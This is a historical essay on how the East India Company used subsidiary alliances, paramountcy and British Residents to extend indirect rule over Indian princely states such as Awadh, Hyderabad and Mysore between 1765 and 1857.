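# Subsidiary alliances, paramountcy and indirect rule over the Indian princely states

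## The Indian states, the East India Company and the terms used

The princely states were the parts of India that hereditary rulers continued to govern while Britain governed the rest of the country directly. Between 1765 and 1947 the East India Company, a London trading corporation, and later the British Crown took over these rulers' defence and diplomacy and claimed final authority over their affairs. The rulers kept their thrones, titles and much of their internal government. According to the Indian States Committee (1929), an official British inquiry, the states covered about two-fifths of India's area and held more than a fifth of its people. Their rulers had many titles (maharaja, nawab, nizam, raja), but British officials called them all princes. The arrangement grew out of the wars that followed the break-up of the Mughal empire.

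### The Mughal empire and its successors

The Mughals, a Muslim dynasty ruling from Delhi, claimed almost the whole subcontinent when the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Forty years later the imperial structure had collapsed, and by the middle of the century the emperor held only a wedge of land about 250 miles long and 100 broad. Banerjee-Dube, in *A History of Modern India*, traces the weakness to how the empire paid its officers. Each officer's rank fixed how many horsemen he had to keep for the emperor. To pay for them he usually got a jagir, the right to collect the land revenue of an area, often for only three or four years. This worked as long as conquest supplied new land to assign and the emperor could keep rival factions in balance. Aurangzeb's long wars in the Deccan, the plateau of southern India, emptied the treasury and brought in more officers who expected rewards. Officers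 whose jagirs yielded less than promised kept fewer soldiers and demanded more from landlords and peasants, and some of the landlords revolted. Historians still disagree about how much each of these problems contributed to the collapse.

The governors of the richer provinces then stopped obeying the emperor, though they stopped short of rebellion. Asaf Jah, the emperor's chief minister, moved to Hyderabad in 1724 and ruled it as his own. The emperor accepted this and recognised him as viceroy of the south, and his successors, the Nizams, still ruled there in 1947. In the same decade the governors of Bengal and of Awadh (which the British spelled Oudh), a province on the Ganges plain, began to appoint their own officials and name their own heirs.

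Elsewhere, soldiers built the new states. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, calls these regimes "commander-ruled" and distinguishes them from those founded by governors. In Mysore, in the south, the general Haidar Ali had taken effective power from the Hindu Wodeyar dynasty by 1761. The Marathas of the western Deccan had garrisoned hill forts for the southern sultans before their leader Shivaji turned them against their employers in the seventeenth century. A hundred years later they formed a loose league, and the Peshwa, a minister at Poona, had become its effective head. Maratha generals were also founding their own dynasties: Sindhia at Gwalior, Holkar at Indore and the Gaikwar at Baroda. In 1761 an Afghan-led army defeated the Marathas at Panipat, north of Delhi, and severely weakened their ability to conquer more territory.

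The Mughal emperor kept his prestige throughout. Anyone who seized territory was eager for recognition from Delhi, according to *A Century of Political Decline*, a history of the later Mughals, and the East India Company minted coins in the emperor's name until 1835. Indians were therefore used to one man holding the title while another held the power well before the British turned this arrangement into a system.

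As Banerjee-Dube points out, strong princes on the edges of the Mughal empire had run their own internal affairs and paid the emperor a yearly tribute. British officials preferred to see their own protection of the princes as almost wholly new. *The Indian Empire* (1907), a volume of the government's *Imperial Gazetteer*, describes it that way, with the Mughals bent on direct dominion and the Marathas as plunderers. This account is too flattering to the British. The eighteenth-century "chaos" it describes was also patchy. Agra, in the middle of the fighting, was a flourishing city until 1787.

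### A trading company with an army

The Company was founded in 1600 and traded in textiles, spices, porcelain and tea. Its main bases were on or near the coast, at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, and for over a century its troops did little more than guard warehouses. That changed in the 1740s, when the wars between Britain and France spread to India, and the English and French companies backed rival claimants to Indian thrones. By the early nineteenth century, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, the Company had 250,000 soldiers, the great majority of them Indians under British officers.

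The money for this came from Bengal. In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey and installed a new one, Mir Jafar. The Company replaced Mir Jafar in 1760, quarrelled with his successor, and restored Mir Jafar in 1763. The ousted successor allied with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, but in 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated their combined force of nearly 40,000 at Buxar. The following year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for a promised 2.6 million rupees a year. Although this formally made the Company a Mughal tax officer, in practice it now had the income of India's richest province.

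Roy describes the politics of the period as a "market for protection". Strong armies tended to come from poor, dry country, and weaker rulers in the fertile plains paid one of them to keep off the others. The main contenders in the north in the 1750s were the Afghans and the Marathas, and the Company joined them after Panipat and the grant of 1765. The Company had better land. Roy estimates that Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with about £14 for Mysore in 1799. Between 1800 and 1853 the revenue of the British territories rose from £8 million to £21 million, while that of all the Indian states together fell to £13 million from somewhere between £14 million and £21 million. The Indian states' accounts are scarce and hard to read, so their figures are rough, but the direction of change is hard to doubt.

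The Company could not pay for its wars out of income. Military spending took 81 per cent of its Indian revenue in 1796–97, and its debt rose from 120 per cent of a year's revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809. It therefore valued the subsidiary alliance, a treaty under which a neighbouring ruler paid for some of the Company's troops and gave up independent diplomacy in return for protection.

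The East India Company did not invent the princes. In *The British construction of indirect rule*, Ramusack (2008) argues that most of them were already political leaders and that, although the British coerced many of them, princes usually wanted something from the bargain too. Ramusack rejects the view of an older school of historians that there would have been no princely states without the British.

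### What the terms mean

*British India* means the provinces that the Company, and from 1858 the Crown, governed directly, such as Bengal and Madras. A *princely state* (officials wrote "Native State", later "Indian State") was a territory in India where a hereditary prince ruled under British supremacy and the law of British India did not apply. *The Indian Empire* offers a practical test for telling them apart, based on the authority in whose name the courts sat. A judge in Madras drew his authority from Parliament and British legislation, while a judge in Mysore drew his from the maharaja. Even where a prince let the British set up a court in his territory, that court was in theory still his.

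A *protectorate* is a state that keeps its own government while a stronger power controls its defence and foreign relations. Travancore, at the southern tip of India, was a protectorate whose maharaja made laws and collected taxes but could not deal with foreign powers. *Suzerainty* is the supremacy of one ruler over another who still governs internally. The Mughal emperor held it over the princes who paid him tribute. British officials could call the princes sovereign even under a suzerain because they treated sovereignty as a set of powers that two rulers might divide.

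*Paramountcy* was the British version of suzerainty, but it went further. The British claimed supremacy over every state at once, including a right to intervene that they always refused to define. This claim could depart far from the treaties, as it did in Hyderabad. In a treaty of 1800 the Company declared that it had no concern with the Nizam's relations, subjects or servants, "with respect to whom His Highness is absolute", but four years later it successfully pressed its own choice of chief minister on the state. The holder of this supremacy was the *Paramount Power*, which the Indian States Committee defined as the Crown acting through its ministers in London and its government in India.

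While these terms describe a legal position, *indirect rule* describes a way of governing in which an outside power controls a territory through its own ruler, who formally stays in office. The historian Michael Fisher, whose definition Ramusack adopts, sets four conditions. Both sides must recognise that the control is effective, a single outside power must exercise it, that power must exclude all rivals, and it must continue to recognise some sovereignty in the local ruler. The third condition excludes the earlier situation in which a weak ruler could still choose among rival protectors. Under the fourth, annexation ends indirect rule.

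Treaties and sanads recur throughout this history. A *treaty* was an agreement between the British and a ruler, such as the Hyderabad treaty of 1800. A *sanad* was a written grant or recognition of rights, a form the British took over from the Mughals. The best-known sanads are those of 1862, in which the Crown recognised the princes' power to adopt heirs. The jurist Henry Maine thought a sanad could bind the giver as firmly as a treaty, even though it looked like a grant from a superior.

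### How many states, and how large

The committee of 1929 sorted the states by their place in the Chamber of Princes, a consultative assembly that the Crown had set up in 1921.

| Class | Number | Area (square miles) | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers with their own seat in the Chamber | 108 | 514,886 | 59,847,186 |
| Rulers who shared twelve elected representatives | 127 | 76,846 | 8,004,114 |
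| Estates, jagirs and others | 327 | 6,406 | 801,674 |
| Total | 562 | 598,138 | 68,652,974 |

Only forty of the 562 states had treaties. More had a sanad or some other written engagement, and the British had recognised the rest "in different ways". Any argument based on the princes' treaty rights therefore leaves out most of the princes.

Hyderabad covered 82,700 square miles, roughly the size of England and Scotland together, and had 12.5 million people and a yearly revenue of about £5 million. By contrast, some holdings in Kathiawar, a peninsula on the west coast, covered only a few acres. Ashton (1977), in *British Policy towards the Indian States*, gives the example of Veja-no-ness, which had 184 inhabitants on 0.29 square miles. Some holdings brought in no more in a year than an ordinary artisan earned.

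The number of states that survived in each region depended a lot on when the British took control. In the south, Hyderabad, Mysore and other strong powers had absorbed the small chiefs before the British arrived, so the Madras government in 1907 dealt with just five states. In central and western India, land was still changing hands when the Company defeated the Marathas in 1817–18. The Company wanted peace, and much of the country was too poor to be worth taxing, so it confirmed whoever held the land and made no general inquiry into titles. *The Indian Empire* says the political situation was "in a moment petrified". That left the Bombay government with 354 states. In most of the Punjab, the Sikh ruler Ranjit Singh could keep absorbing his neighbours for decades more, and the Company annexed the resulting territory as one block in 1849.

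The states had little in common internally. Kashmir had a Hindu ruler and mostly Muslim subjects, and Hyderabad the reverse. Mysore and Travancore had representative assemblies by the 1920s. Of the 108 larger states, thirty had legislative councils, most of them only consultative, and forty had high courts roughly on the British Indian model. Ashton doubts that these institutions restrained the princes much, because in most states the prince could change the law and dismiss judges at will.

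Other sources give different totals. *The Indian Empire* gives 175 states under the central government and "about 500" under the provinces, or some 675, but the entries in its tables add up to 693. Those entries include 47 states in Burma that were legally part of British India, and sixteen in Central India that were "not really States", since their chiefs had no land, only a guaranteed cash income. Without these the total is 630. The tables also include Bhutan and the states of Baluchistan, on the Persian border. Ashton gives a total of 655 and notes that the 1929 survey left out Baluchistan and the North-West Frontier. Accounts of the British departure in 1947 usually give 565.

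Most of this disagreement is about very small places. Of the 327 units in the committee's lowest class, 286 were petty holdings in Kathiawar and neighbouring Gujarat, and the whole class held barely one per cent of the states' land and people. Whether a few villages under a hereditary chief made a state was a matter of judgement. The total area depends more on which outlying territories are counted. *The Indian Empire* gives the states 824,283 square miles, 226,000 more than the committee does, and Baluchistan, Burma and Bhutan account for about 165,000 of the difference.

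### Outline of dates

- **1765:** The Mughal emperor grants the Company the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.
- **1799:** The Company and its allies defeat Tipu Sultan, Haidar Ali's son, and the Wodeyars return to Mysore.
- **1817–18:** The last Maratha war leaves the Company without a serious rival in central and western India.
- **1856:** The Company annexes Awadh.
- **1857–58:** Indian soldiers and some rulers rise against the Company; the Crown takes over its government.
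- **1862:** Sanads recognise the princes' right to adopt heirs.
- **1921:** The Crown sets up the Chamber of Princes.
- **1926:** The Viceroy, Lord Reading, tells the Nizam that British supremacy does not rest on treaties alone.
- **1939:** Negotiations for a federation of British India and the states fail.
- **1947:** Britain leaves India, and paramountcy ends.
- **1971:** India abolishes the privy purses, the yearly payments it had guaranteed to its former rulers.

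## The subsidiary alliance, 1765 to 1805

The subsidiary alliance developed over about fifty years from a simpler transaction, in which a ruler hired European-trained soldiers for a single campaign and paid their extra costs. If the danger lasted, or the Company thought it did, the troops stayed and the fee became a fixed charge. The ruler had to pay it in cash at regular intervals, although his income rose and fell with the monsoon. According to Panikkar's *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858* (1929), the subsidy generally took about a third of a state's revenue, and the Company knew that rulers could not easily pay so much on time.

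When rulers fell behind on the subsidy, they borrowed at high interest from Indian bankers and Europeans, and the Company added any unpaid amount to the next year's bill. It then proposed to take land instead of cash. The ruler permanently gave up the districts and their revenue, and in return no longer owed the subsidy.

Meanwhile the ruler was losing the means to manage without the Company. He agreed to deal with other governments only through the British, to employ no other Europeans without British consent, and often to disband much of his own army. After that he had no ally to turn to, and the strongest force in his territory took its orders from the Company. The order of these terms varied. In Awadh, the Company limited the size of the ruler's army seven years before it stationed a permanent garrison there.

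### French beginnings and the frontier of Bengal

The French made alliances of this kind before the English company did. In 1749 Joseph-François Dupleix, governor of the French settlement at Pondicherry, lent troops to claimants to the thrones of Hyderabad and the Carnatic, the coastal state around Madras. Their combined army killed the Carnatic's ruler, and the English company, fearing for its trade, backed his son Muhammad Ali. The French officer Charles de Bussy kept a force at the Nizam's court in Hyderabad from 1751. In 1753, almost half a century before Wellesley's treaties, the Nizam assigned the French a long strip of the east coast, the Northern Circars, to cover the force's pay.

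The English took over part of this arrangement when they defeated the French on that coast in 1759. In a treaty quoted in *The Origins of Indirect Rule in India* (Datla, 2015), the Nizam granted them Masulipatam and nearby districts "in the same manner as was done to the French". He also promised to keep French troops out of his service.

In the north, the Company's main concern was the defence of Bengal. After the Company's victory at Buxar in 1764, Clive restored the defeated nawab of Awadh, Shuja-ud-daula, rather than try to annex Awadh, because annexation would have given the Company a long land frontier facing the Marathas and the Afghans. The nawab agreed to pay 50 lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000, and a lakh of rupees was worth about £10,000). Awadh would now be a buffer between Bengal and its enemies, at the nawab's expense.

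Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772 and became the first governor-general in 1774, made this a general policy, which later writers called the "ring fence". He wanted any war fought in a neighbour's territory, with the neighbour paying for the troops. In 1773 he sold Shuja-ud-daula the districts of Kora and Allahabad, which the Marathas also claimed, for another 50 lakh rupees. Hastings told the Company's directors that the sale would make the nawab "more dependent on us", since the nawab and the Marathas were unlikely to combine while they were quarrelling over the same land. Hastings had plainly stated the policy of deliberate dependence 25 years before Wellesley, who is usually credited with it.

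Parliament tried to stop the Company's expansion with Pitt's India Act of 1784, which barred the governor-general from starting unprovoked wars or guaranteeing more rulers' territory without orders from London. Lord Cornwallis, who took office in 1786, largely obeyed. But as Panikkar points out, the prohibition did not protect states that already had treaties with the Company. Muhammad Ali, the ruler of the Carnatic, had in 1784 been the first ruler to accept a ban on independent foreign relations, and Cornwallis made him leave the Carnatic's defence entirely to the British.

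### Awadh, 1765 to 1801

Under the treaty of 1765 the Company would send part or all of its army if anyone attacked Shuja-ud-daula, and he would pay the extraordinary expenses. He kept control of his own foreign policy. When critics of Wellesley brought charges over Awadh in the House of Commons in 1806, they cited this treaty as proof that the nawab had been, as Hansard records, "the sovereign of a state perfectly independent".

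The Company's commander-in-chief, Sir Robert Barker, was convinced that Shuja-ud-daula, the nawab of Oudh, would try to avenge his defeat at Buxar. In 1768 a deputation persuaded the nawab to limit his army to 35,000 men. He could have 10,000 cavalry and 10,000 trained infantry, but 9,500 of the 35,000 had to remain irregulars, without English-style arms, uniforms or drill (Basu 1943, *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*).

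In 1773 Shuja-ud-daula, the nawab of Awadh, gained the right to call for a Company brigade at 210,000 rupees a month. A brigade consisted of a regiment of Europeans, six battalions of Indian infantry and a company of artillery. He used one the next year to conquer the Rohillas, Afghan chiefs on his north-western border, and promised the Company another 4 million rupees for its help. When he died in January 1775, the majority on the governing council in Calcutta decided that the treaty had lapsed, so his son Asaf-ud-daula had to negotiate a new one. It made the brigade permanent, raised the price by almost a quarter and gave the Company Benares and its dependent districts. In 1777 the Company posted a second brigade at Fathgarh, which stayed there although the Company had described the posting as temporary.

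| Date | Company troops in Awadh | Yearly charge to the nawab |
|---|---|---|
| 1765 | None, unless someone attacked him | Extraordinary costs of the campaign |
| 1773 | One brigade when he asked for it | 25.2 lakh rupees, if he kept it all year |
| 1775 | One permanent brigade | 31.2 lakh |
| 1777 | Two brigades | 48.6 lakh |
| 1787 | Two brigades | 50 lakh, in settlement of all claims |
| 1798 | At least 10,000 men | 76 lakh |
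| 1801 | As many as the Company chose | No cash; land rated at 135 lakh |

Asaf-ud-daula spent years trying to get rid of the second brigade. He told the Company in 1779 that he could not pay for it. In 1781 Hastings agreed to withdraw it, but the brigade stayed. Hastings agreed again in 1784, but dropped the plan when he returned to Calcutta and found his council opposed. The directors in London then asked for the withdrawal themselves, but the acting governor-general, John Macpherson, talked them out of it, arguing that the Company had to defend Awadh or risk losing Bengal. Basu thinks that Awadh was then in no serious danger from its neighbours as long as it stayed friendly with the Company. The Company's own finances were a better reason for keeping the brigade in Awadh, because it feared Mysore and the Marathas too much to dismiss the troops and could barely afford to pay them itself.

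On top of the fixed rates, the nawab paid extra whenever the troops marched out of their quarters, and he paid for the British Resident's establishment at Lucknow, his capital. The Company also claimed 26 lakh for military stores. His ministers objected that many of these goods had never arrived, and the next year's accounts contained another 14 lakh for stores. The ministers told the Resident that if the Company would not even consider a deduction, he might as well take the country. Accountants in Lucknow and Calcutta kept separate books and arrived at different balances. In 1784 Hastings and the ministers settled on arrears of 73 lakh, and current charges added 33 lakh by September. The nawab paid 68 lakh that year and still owed 38 lakh.

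Cornwallis later calculated that the Company had overcharged Awadh by 34 lakh a year for nine years, and in 1787 he reduced the demand to 50 lakh. But by then the nawab had other creditors. In 1792 he was paying 36 to 48 per cent annual interest on some of his loans. By mid-1795 he owed about 102 lakh, half to English lenders and half to Indian bankers. All but one of the bankers gave up future interest and a little of their principal in exchange for repayment over six years. The English refused similar terms, and he repaid their principal in full from his private treasury, half in gold and half in silver.

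The subsidy was only partly to blame for this. An account for 1796–97 put Awadh's gross revenue at 238 lakh rupees. Asaf-ud-daula's private expenses took 74 lakh of it, more than he spent on his own army and half as much again as the subsidy Cornwallis had fixed. A few years earlier he was spending 25 lakh a year on feeding animals, including about 2,000 elephants. But even a more frugal ruler would have had trouble planning around a charge that the Company could raise at every succession.

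The alliance also made it hard for him to build an army that could replace the garrison. Under the treaty of 1775 he could not employ Europeans without the governor-general's approval, and Cornwallis refused on principle to lend British officers to Indian princes. In 1784 the nawab's ministers devised a cheaper system of defence, with their own soldiers in a chain of frontier forts and one Company brigade in support. Hastings approved of the plan, but Macpherson rejected it. Macpherson also insisted that the nawab disband about 3,000 of his best men, who served under a British captain named Frith and cost 25,000 rupees a month. The Fathgarh brigade, which the nawab had to keep, cost 145,000 a month even when it stayed in its quarters. Basu attributes the decay of the rest of the army both to the alliance and to the indifference of Asaf-ud-daula, who had scattered most of his troops among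 the revenue collectors. Many of the collectors kept fewer men than they charged for.

Asaf-ud-daula died in September 1797. The governor-general, Sir John Shore, recognised Wazir Ali as his successor, then replaced him with the late nawab's brother, Saadat Ali. Saadat Ali's treaty of February 1798 raised the subsidy to 76 lakh and gave the Company the fort of Allahabad, which Asaf-ud-daula had been unwilling to surrender. The new subsidy equalled 32 per cent of the revenue of 1796–97, close to the third that Panikkar regards as normal.

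Richard Wellesley, who succeeded Shore in 1798, warned of an invasion by Zaman Shah, the ruler of Afghanistan, and demanded that Saadat Ali replace most of his own soldiers with more of the Company's. Saadat Ali offered to abdicate, but withdrew the offer when he saw that Wellesley wanted the Company to take over the government. In January 1801 Wellesley gave him a choice between handing over the whole administration and ceding territory, and later sent his brother Henry to Lucknow to get an answer. Saadat Ali signed a treaty on 10 November, which the catalogue of The National Archives lists as being for "cession of Territory in commutation of Subsidy".

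The ceded land had a gross revenue of 135 lakh rupees a year, nearly twice the subsidy of 1798. However, Wellesley's additional troops had added around 50 lakh to the yearly charge, so the land was worth only slightly more than the payments it replaced. The exchange looks fair only if one accepts that Saadat Ali should have paid for troops he had tried to refuse. The Company released him from all further military charges and promised to defend his remaining territory. He could keep four battalions of infantry, a battalion of irregulars, 2,000 cavalry and 300 gunners. Basu describes the cession as practically half of Awadh. The land's revenue equalled 57 per cent of Awadh's revenue in 1796–97, though the two valuations may not be strictly comparable.

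### Hyderabad, 1766 to 1800

In Hyderabad the Company at first paid the ruler. Under treaties of 1766 and 1768, it secured the rest of the Northern Circars from Nizam Ali Khan in return for an annual payment. It also promised to send him troops at his expense when he needed them, if it could spare them. Datla cites a 1781 letter in which the Nizam described the districts as leased to the Company and the payment as tribute. He saw himself as the Company's superior, and the Company as a tenant that also supplied soldiers.

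The Nizam's position was weaker than this language suggests. Hyderabad was the weakest of the four main powers in India at the time, and it lay between Mysore and the Marathas. In 1789 Cornwallis gave the Nizam a letter promising that he could have the troops whenever he asked, on condition that he did not use them against the Company's allies. Cornwallis chose a letter because he thought Pitt's Act prevented him from making a new treaty. In 1792 Parliament declared that the letter was as binding as a treaty.

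Under this condition, Shore refused to help the Nizam when the Marathas attacked in 1795, because they were allies of the Company. The Marathas overwhelmed the Nizam's army at Kharda. Panikkar thinks Shore read the letter correctly and could not have risked a long Maratha war in any case. The Nizam, who had been paying for British troops chiefly as protection against the Marathas, felt betrayed. He built up a corps of about 14,000 men under French officers.

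Wellesley arrived in 1798 intending to fight Tipu Sultan of Mysore and could not leave this corps on his flank. The Resident at Hyderabad, James Achilles Kirkpatrick, won over the Nizam's chief minister and negotiated a treaty in September. The Nizam agreed to dismiss the French officers and to maintain six battalions of Company infantry permanently. Panikkar puts the subsidy at 2,617,100 rupees a year. Other histories give 2,417,100, so one figure is probably a misprint. The French-led corps disbanded without a fight.

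In October 1800 a second treaty enlarged the force to eight battalions and two regiments of cavalry. The Nizam also agreed to let the Company settle his disputes with other powers. In return the Company promised to defend him against the Marathas too, a protection he had lacked at Kharda. To pay for the troops he ceded all the land he had gained from Mysore in the wars of 1790–92 and 1799. Wellesley calculated that the Company had received territory worth 62 lakh a year in place of a subsidy of 40 lakh, and recommended the same method for Awadh.

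These terms were less harsh than the ones he later imposed on Saadat Ali. The Nizam kept the territory he had held before 1790 and gave up what he had since conquered with British help. But he had fought in those wars as an ally, and the garrison was now his only remaining gain from them.

Wellesley was prouder of the treaty of 1798 than of anything else he did in India. In his official portrait at Calcutta he holds a paper labelled with its name. In a despatch to the Resident at Hyderabad, his government explained that he wanted such treaties to place the states "in such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they could not do anything dangerous to it. Panikkar dates the despatch to 4 February 1804, though some accounts place it in 1801.

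It is harder to judge how much defence motivated Wellesley. He wrote constantly about French intrigues, and several Indian armies did have French officers. Panikkar doubts that he believed in this danger, and quotes a letter of October 1800 to Lady Anne Barnard in which Wellesley promised to "heap kingdoms upon kingdoms". The letter is private and sounds half joking, so it is weak evidence of a plan. The financial terms are better evidence, because the security of Bengal did not require the Company to take 62 lakh of revenue for a 40-lakh debt.

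### Mysore and the Marathas

The Company and the Nizam defeated and killed Tipu in 1799 and divided much of his kingdom between them. Wellesley installed a child of the old Wodeyar dynasty to rule the rest, and the child's government had to pay 700,000 pagodas a year, or roughly 25 lakh rupees, for the Company's garrison. Wellesley could write the treaty as he liked because he was dealing with a conquered state. He told the directors that he had reserved "the most extensive and indisputable rights of interposition" in its internal affairs because he had seen the problems that divided authority had caused in Awadh and the Carnatic.

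Panikkar uses this contrast well. In the other treaties the Company promised to leave the ruler absolute over his own subjects, as it did in Hyderabad in 1800. Wellesley found these promises inconvenient and left them out where he could, which suggests that they were real concessions. Panikkar had a professional interest in the point, since he was working for the Chamber of Princes when he gave these lectures, but the argument seems sound, at least for the larger states that had bargained with the Company before it could dictate to them.

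The Marathas were the last major power outside the system. Wellesley hoped to control them through the Peshwa, their nominal head, but Sindhia and Holkar persuaded the Peshwa to refuse an alliance. Then Holkar defeated the Peshwa's army outside Poona in October 1802. The Peshwa, Baji Rao II, fled to the British at Bassein, near Bombay, and signed a treaty of alliance on 31 December. He accepted at least 6,000 Company infantry, ceded land worth 26 lakh rupees a year to pay for them and gave up independent diplomacy. British troops put him back in Poona the following May.

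Sindhia and other Maratha leaders rejected the treaty the Peshwa had signed, and Wellesley went to war with them in 1803. The fighting was expensive, and the campaign against Holkar went badly. The directors recalled Wellesley in 1805 and sent out Cornwallis, who died within months. His successor, Sir George Barlow, abandoned several of the Company's commitments in central India.

### Why rulers signed

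Some rulers had very little choice. The ruler of Mysore was a child whom the Company had put on the throne, Baji Rao was a refugee, and Saadat Ali owed his position to Shore. By 1801 Saadat Ali was choosing between losing half his country and losing all of it. The Company sometimes pretended otherwise. In a letter of 1822 its government in Bengal admitted that it had made the Nizam maintain troops near his capital "for our private views", and had then announced that he had spontaneously asked for them.

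Coercion explains less about the earlier agreements. Shuja-ud-daula benefited from his. He regained his throne after losing a war, then used a hired brigade to conquer his neighbours. Hastings reported that Shuja-ud-daula had even offered to hold Awadh as a vassal of the British king. His son bore most of the burden, but Shuja-ud-daula was not necessarily short-sighted, because he had no obvious reason to expect that the Company's government in Calcutta would declare his treaty void as soon as he died.

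Rivalry among the Indian states is the traditional explanation, and much evidence supports it. After returning to India, Bussy wondered in the 1780s whether France could unite the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore against the English. Instead he found the Marathas and the Nizam allied against Tipu, a plan that he said "marvellously suits the English" (quoted in Gandhi's *Modern South India*). The Company encouraged these divisions. According to *History of Tipu Sultan*, Macpherson offered the Marathas and the Nizam help against Mysore in 1786, and Cornwallis tried to form a coalition with them the next year. This is hard to reconcile with Panikkar's account, in which Cornwallis refused all such alliances until Tipu attacked Travancore, which was under the Company's protection.

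But rivalry alone does not explain why these governments preferred the Company to one another. In *Commitment and Conquest*, the economists Oak and Swamy (2009) observe that the Company's military strength could have frightened everyone else into a coalition against it. They argue that this did not happen because Indian rulers found the Company's promises more credible than each other's. In a later version of the paper (2010), they describe this credibility as imperfect but essential to the Company's success.

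Historians have often argued that the Company's Indian allies were myopic and failed to see the long-term threat it posed. In *Myopia or strategic behavior*, Oak and Swamy (2012) study the negotiations before the war of 1790–92, in which the Nizam and the Marathas joined the Company against Tipu, and conclude that the allies were acting strategically. Pitt's Act had limited the Company's freedom to attack without provocation, so its partners had more reason than before to believe that it would not attack them next.

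This is persuasive for 1790. The Company kept its bargain with its allies after that war, and both gained territory from Mysore. However, the Act restrained the Company from attacking independent states and did much less for states that had already accepted the Company's protection. Other rulers could see how the Company treated a dependent ally in Awadh, where it had been breaking promises about the second brigade since 1781. The Act also depended on a governor-general willing to follow it. Cornwallis and Shore mostly were, but Wellesley found ways around his orders, and no one in Hyderabad or Poona could have foreseen in 1790 that he would be appointed.

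By 1798 the Nizam had learned from his defeat at Kharda that a limited alliance with the Company was useless against the Marathas, the enemy he feared most. A permanent alliance offered him protection from them, but he had to dismiss his only modern troops not under British command. Given his neighbours, he may not have had a better option. Panikkar argues that he ensured his own downfall by letting the Company crush the Marathas, but a Maratha victory might have ended his rule sooner.

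Rulers who refused an alliance could also lose territory. Sindhia fought in 1803 and lost Delhi and the surrounding country. But his 1804 treaty still acknowledged his independence, and he kept a large army of his own, which Saadat Ali had been unable to do even though he had not fought.

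## How British Residents gained control at Indian courts, 1798 to 1857

The Company's representative at an allied court was called the Resident. Officially he was a diplomat who carried messages between the two governments and checked that the ruler kept to his treaty. By the 1820s some Residents were also choosing chief ministers, settling successions and sending British officers into the districts.

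Michael Fisher's definition of indirect rule, quoted by Ramusack, requires the outside power's control to be "determinative" as well as exclusive. Wellesley's treaties had shut out Britain's rivals, but they do not explain how the British came to determine what an ally's government did. A Resident usually had no authority to give orders to anyone in the ruler's service and could only advise.

Some rulers had promised to take this advice. In the treaty of 1801 Saadat Ali of Awadh agreed to act "in conformity to the counsel" of the Company's officers, and in 1805 the ruler of Travancore agreed to pay British advice his "utmost attention". The Nizam of Hyderabad made no such promise in 1800, yet Residents interfered in his government at least as much. The wording of the treaties therefore explains rather little of the Residents' influence, which came from their power to protect or ruin rulers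 and ministers.

For *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, Fisher (1984) compiled biographies of 615 British officials, virtually everyone who served in the Company's diplomatic branch, or "political line", before 1858. Officers of the Madras army were the largest group. Connections helped people get posts. When the Resident at Gwalior fell ill in 1783, the governor-general temporarily gave the post to the Resident's younger brother, who commanded his escort.

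A Resident's work varied widely from court to court. The Resident at Delhi governed the surrounding country in the Mughal emperor's name, while the Residents with Sindhia and the raja of Berar were for years little more than ambassadors. At Murshidabad, where the nawabs of Bengal had lost their government long before, the Resident had almost nothing to do. Henry Torrens, a poet whom the Company posted there after several unhappy appointments, took the posting as a sign that his superiors had sidelined him.

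### Troops and letters

A Resident could call on the subsidiary force, but he seldom had to use it against the ruler. More often the ruler needed it, because he had disbanded much of his own army and still had to collect revenue from landholders with forts and armed followers. When the nawab Saadat Ali asked for troops against such men, the Resident at Lucknow, John Baillie, first wanted to know whether the landholder owed the money, so he had to examine assessments and accounts. The promise to help keep order thus gave the Resident a reason to review the nawab's revenue administration.

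Residents sometimes used force at court. In 1815 followers of one of the Nizam's younger sons seized a man attached to the Hyderabad Residency. The Resident, Henry Russell, sent troops into the city, and the Nizam confined the unruly princes in the fort of Golconda.

Residents also controlled rulers' letters, though less visibly. An allied ruler had to send his letters to other governments through the Resident. His letters to the governor-general normally went the same way, so the Resident could send his own version of events with them. To detect secret letters, Residents employed newswriters and cultivated informants in the palace. They also learned to check seals and handwriting for forgeries.

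Residents got much of their best information through their Indian secretaries, the munshis. Before the last war with Tipu Sultan, the munshi of William Palmer, the Resident at Poona, heard from a friend in a rival's service that the Peshwa and Sindhia were plotting to attack the Nizam and ally with Tipu. The story comes from Callie Wilkinson's article *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (2019), a study of Residents and their munshis.

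### Guarantees and successions

The diwan, or chief minister, managed the state's revenue and received most of the Resident's requests. If he owed his post to the British, the Resident could get a great deal done without confronting the ruler. The Company also guaranteed the pensions, property or personal safety of other people at court against the ruler.

In Baroda these guarantees grew out of an Indian practice. Arab mercenaries had stood surety for the Gaikwar's debts and for the safety of people who dealt with his government. When the Company helped remove the Arabs in 1802–03, it took over many of their guarantees, and bankers and officials could now appeal to the Resident.

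In Awadh the king himself paid for the guarantees. In 1825 Ghazi-ud-din Haidar lent the Company 100 lakh rupees in perpetuity at 5 per cent interest, and the Company used the interest to pay pensions to members of his household and to his minister, Agha Mir. It also guaranteed the minister's person and property. According to the *History of British India*, the next king briefly kept Agha Mir in office, then dismissed him and made demands against him. The Company let him retire to Cawnpore, in British territory. The guarantee meant that the king could no longer recover money from a fallen minister in the usual way, by seizing his property.

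Successions gave the Resident his best opportunity, because a claimant without a secure throne would agree to almost any terms. When the king of Awadh died in July 1837, the Resident, John Low, chose the king's uncle, Muhammad Ali Shah, to succeed him and had him sign a promise to accept any new treaty the governor-general proposed. The widow of an earlier king then broke into the palace with armed followers and enthroned a boy, Munna Jan, whom she presented as the late king's son. When they refused Low's order to leave, Company troops fired grapeshot into the throne hall and stormed it. Low enthroned Muhammad Ali Shah the same morning.

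### Chairs, shoes and titles

At Mughal courts a person's rank showed in where he stood or sat, what he gave the ruler and what he received. A courtier who offered the ruler gold coins and accepted a robe of honour from him acknowledged the ruler as his superior. Residents took part in these exchanges and also tried to change them. Fisher (1990) argues in *The Resident in Court Ritual, 1764–1858* that the formal meetings reflected the shift of power and partly determined it, because people in India and Britain judged each side's standing by what they saw.

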